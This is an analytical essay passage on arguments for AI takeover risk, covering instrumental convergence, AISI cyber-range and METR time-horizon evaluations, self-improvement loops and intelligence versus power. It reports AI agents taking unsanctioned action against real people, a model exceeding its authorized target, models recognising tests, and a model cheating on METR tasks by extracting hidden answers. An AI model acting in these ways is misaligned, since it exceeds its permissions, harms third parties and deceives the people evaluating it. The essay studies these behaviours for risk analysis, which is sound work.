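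There is some evidence that AI systems exceed their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran one security challenge 122 times and found in July 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that when tasks were difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But a system may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, and Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in the next model.

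Step 3 is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five aims that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as this didn't set back any of its goals. Bostrom accepts that drawbacks can change the conclusion. For example, a machine with access to reliable experts might gain little by acquiring more knowledge itself.

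Stockfish plays chess extremely well but does nothing to stop people from closing the program, because its predictions and actions cover only the game. Step 3 therefore depends on the breadth of a system's knowledge as well as its skill at planning. The system must be able to predict that somebody might switch it off and find actions that would prevent this. It also needs a goal that extends into the future, which a model that answers one question and stops may not have.

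Step 4 doesn't require machines to hate people. The Singularity Institute, a research group that studied these risks, attributed the danger to indifference, since people need scarce resources to survive and machines might use those resources for something else.

None of these steps requires consciousness or a human way of thinking. Muehlhauser (2012) explicitly avoids assuming either in a related argument about an intelligence explosion. The steps do require understanding in a more modest sense, because the system must predict how people and machines will behave in situations it hasn't met before. If language models only imitated familiar text, they would probably make bad predictions in an unfamiliar conflict and lose it. So the debate about whether they really understand anything is relevant to this risk only when it leads to different forecasts of what they can do.

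XiXiDu's *The Futility of Intelligence* objects that the word "intelligence" explains nothing in such arguments. If someone predicts that an AI will take over the world through superhuman intelligence, they could replace "intelligence" with "magic" and explain just as much about how it would happen. Commenters replied that "the cheetah won because it was fast" is informative, since it rules out a head start, and that reading Clausewitz to a dog would not make it a good general. These replies show that the word can describe a real difference in ability, but not that a machine with more of this ability could defeat people who have armies and power stations. To judge that, it helps to look at what existing systems can do over a long series of actions.

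### Long tasks in computer security

AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimated that these would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

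Small differences in reliability compound over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and a model had one try at each, raising its success rate per step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would double its chance of finishing from 30 to 60 per cent, even if it learned no new facts. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often try again. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts.

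The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects because it had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI later built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run with their safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the test took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

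The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and combined what they learned. This behaviour, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations, makes pure recall an unlikely explanation for their success, though the models surely drew on a great deal of stored knowledge about computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

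Zero Energy had automated protection but still no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that it is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI, however, regards the results as a minimum, because better supporting software or a larger budget might improve them.

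AI systems can do much less well at sustained action in other settings. In a 141-hour test in the video game Minecraft, GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI system. Then an explosion destroyed its equipment, and it spent several hours doing little except growing potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. This behaviour could equally come from a weakness in planning or from something like the discouragement a person might feel after such a setback.

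### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The length is the time a skilled person needs, which may be very different from the time the model takes. METR fits a curve that can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* is how sharply success declines on longer tasks. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model completes half of four-hour tasks, a third of eight-hour tasks and 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. For a manager who needs reliable work, the 80 per cent horizon matters more than the 50 per cent horizon.

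To estimate *h*, researchers need tasks that the model often fails. AISI uses a similar method for security tasks. Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. Longer tasks are expensive to build because researchers ideally pay experts to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes.

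Models can also get a high score without doing the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Counting them as successes would overstate how useful the model is, but counting them simply as failures would understate what it can do, because such cheating takes skill at steering towards a high score.

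*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's latest results and concludes that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, METR added much longer tasks, and recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The models still did worse than people on work that requires judgment and has no checkable answer.

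An important limit of time horizons is that they don't account for how easily a model can detect its mistakes. Repairing a program against a set of tests and deciding which program a company should write may each take a week, but in the first task the model can use the tests to find its mistakes.

### Two ways for systems to improve

The 2025 essay that defines fluid intelligence as the gain from extra thinking also describes two loops through which AI systems could improve themselves.

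An AI system can use the knowledge it produces to produce more. AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, first learned from human games. It then searched for good moves while playing against itself, and its developers trained its networks on the results. The improved networks guided a better search, which produced better games to learn from. A drug company's AI could similarly propose experiments, record the results and use them to choose the next experiments.

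In the other loop, a system improves the way it thinks. It might discover a better training method, or a better procedure for deciding which lines of reasoning to pursue, and use that to look for the next improvement. This loop is closer to Good's intelligence explosion. The two loops can overlap, because a system may need to accumulate a lot of knowledge about AI before it finds a better way to reason.

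The speed of the second loop depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose a system takes 12 months to find an improvement that doubles its speed at research. If each further improvement takes the same amount of work, the system finds the next one in 6 months and the one after that in 3. The infinite series would take 24 months, although physical limits would end the speedup long before then. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months and there is no explosion. If each takes four times as much, progress slows down. Good had not ruled out these last two cases when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

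The first loop can run only as fast as feedback arrives from the world. A program can play a game of Go in seconds, but testing whether a drug prevents dementia takes far longer. The essay suggested in 2025 that language models had trouble completing this loop because they lacked clear feedback and had too many ideas to explore. Progress should therefore be fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

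The loops also differ in who controls the results. A new proof or a recipe for a better battery can appear in a journal, where anyone can check and use it. A company can also keep such knowledge in a private database, or the knowledge may exist only in a model's parameters, where even the company cannot easily read it. A better way of reasoning would probably stay with whoever discovered it, and would give them an advantage in every field at once. But it might be short enough to leak in a single file, so the advantage might not last unless the owner had far more computing power than its rivals.

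Evidence from 2026 on whether progress is accelerating is mixed. Estimates of how quickly time horizons double have become shorter:

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI's analysis of METR data, May 2026 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
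| METR, November 2026, as Faisal reports it | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also did better than AISI's February trend predicted. However, the estimates cover different tasks, and METR changed its set of tasks before its last estimate. Faster growth wouldn't prove that systems are improving themselves, because companies have also been spending more on computers.

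OpenAI's own classification is more direct evidence. Zvi quotes the company's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that threshold as roughly equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That would speed up the loop, but people would still be part of it.

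In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues against rapid acceleration. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real work. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He suspects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. Staff may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's data still bear more directly on how much AI speeds up research than benchmarks do.

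### Keeping knowledge apart from action

If the danger comes from steering, developers could try to build systems that know a great deal and steer very little. Eric Drexler proposed a version of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that people can get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task and then stops. One service might design a bridge, another might check the design and a third might estimate its cost. Developing new services could also be a service. Such a collection could match or exceed human ability across all fields without containing a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

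Drexler also criticised the usual idea of superintelligence for confusing learning with competence. A person who can learn surgery and a person who can perform it are both called intelligent. The two abilities are hard to separate in people but not in AI, where a fixed copy of a trained system (a skill program, in Chollet's terms) can do all the useful or harmful work without learning anything more.

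Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different separation in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would be designed to describe the world accurately and report its own uncertainty, but not to change the world. If asked whether a new material will crack in the cold, it might give a 70 per cent chance. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the probability were too high.

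Both proposals face the objection that users will add the missing agency. Someone who wants to make money could ask the Scientist AI which of ten actions is most likely to succeed, carry out the best one, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do this automatically, and the combined system would act as an agent even though the Scientist AI alone does not. Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that there would be strong economic pressure to build such agents, since a company that waits for a person to approve every step will often lose to one that doesn't. Developers have already turned language models into agents by adding tools, memory and reinforcement learning to systems first trained to predict text, so that they could carry out long tasks.

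A further objection is that excellent prediction itself requires steering. To predict how a new material behaves, a scientist may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that the equipment is too weak and change the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. The objection applies more strongly to a system that must discover new physics than to one that answers questions from existing data. Steering its own thoughts is also less dangerous than steering a power grid, provided the system does nothing but think.

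The separation can still be useful despite both objections. Drexler claimed only that nobody has to build a dangerous agent to get the benefits, not that nobody could build one. A guardrail could also make agents safer when companies use it, whether by choice or because governments require it. But it would offer little protection against someone who removed it, so the safety of these designs depends on who controls the systems as well as how they work.

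### Intelligence and power

According to step 5 of the argument, the better steerer will win. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that this is wrong about where power comes from. He says that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Powerful people mostly get their power from authority and trust, which let them direct millions of people. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him became very powerful. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary economic ways, rather than one AI to outwit humanity.

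The Stalin example is an objection to a loose definition of intelligence, but not to Legg and Hutter's measure, which tests every agent in the same environments. A dictator's army and police are part of his environment. To compare his intelligence with a physicist's, one would have to give both the same position and see what each achieved. But this answer weakens the argument about risk, because if resources belong to the environment, a very intelligent machine that starts with few of them may not achieve much.

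Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and point out that people's power comes largely from technology and not from their brains. People can use AI to strengthen their own defences, and they can limit what a system has permission to do. A bank can require two employees to approve every large transfer even if its AI is more intelligent than they are. They also expect organisations to adopt AI gradually, especially where mistakes would be serious, which would give them time to find problems.

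A commenter on Patel's essay argued that AI systems could overcome some of these limits by working in large numbers. Thousands of nearly identical copies might cooperate more closely than any group of people, and one system could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of how to influence others. Copies wouldn't automatically cooperate, since each could have a different task, but they would need less time to build trust than strangers do.

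Some kinds of power also require no public authority. Whoever has the right access can control a computer network, whether or not anyone regards them as legitimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at Zero Energy cost $168 per success. A human security team might have stopped it, so the result gives some support to both sides. Skill at steering can produce power quickly where defences are weak, and institutions can strengthen those defences. Institutions can also hand over power voluntarily, as a company does when it lets an AI agent sign contracts because its competitors have done so.

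I think the sceptics are right that step 5 does not follow from superior intelligence alone. It becomes more plausible if people give AI systems wide access and authority before the conflict in step 4 begins, so it depends as much on what companies and governments decide as on the systems themselves.

### Mistakes that each account invites

People who judge intelligence by stored knowledge are likely to mistake wide knowledge for competence. A hospital manager may assume that a model can look after a ward because it answers every question about drug interactions, even though the ward also needs somebody to notice that a blood test never came back. They can also miss a growing danger. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had much of the same published knowledge about computer security as GPT-6 Astra, yet Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Astra succeeded in every completed run.

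People who judge intelligence by the use of knowledge may dismiss a capable system as mere recall, even though an attack on a network does no less damage when the attacker relies on memorized methods. Inefficient learning doesn't make a system harmless either. A model that needed trillions of tokens to acquire a skill can still use it, and its developer can run thousands of copies.

The use account can also make success in one field seem more general than it is. A model that can break into a simulated network may be poor at keeping a business running for a year, and spending hours growing potatoes in a game doesn't show that a model would fail to break into a network. Someone who looks only for systems that act may overlook the danger from one that just answers questions.
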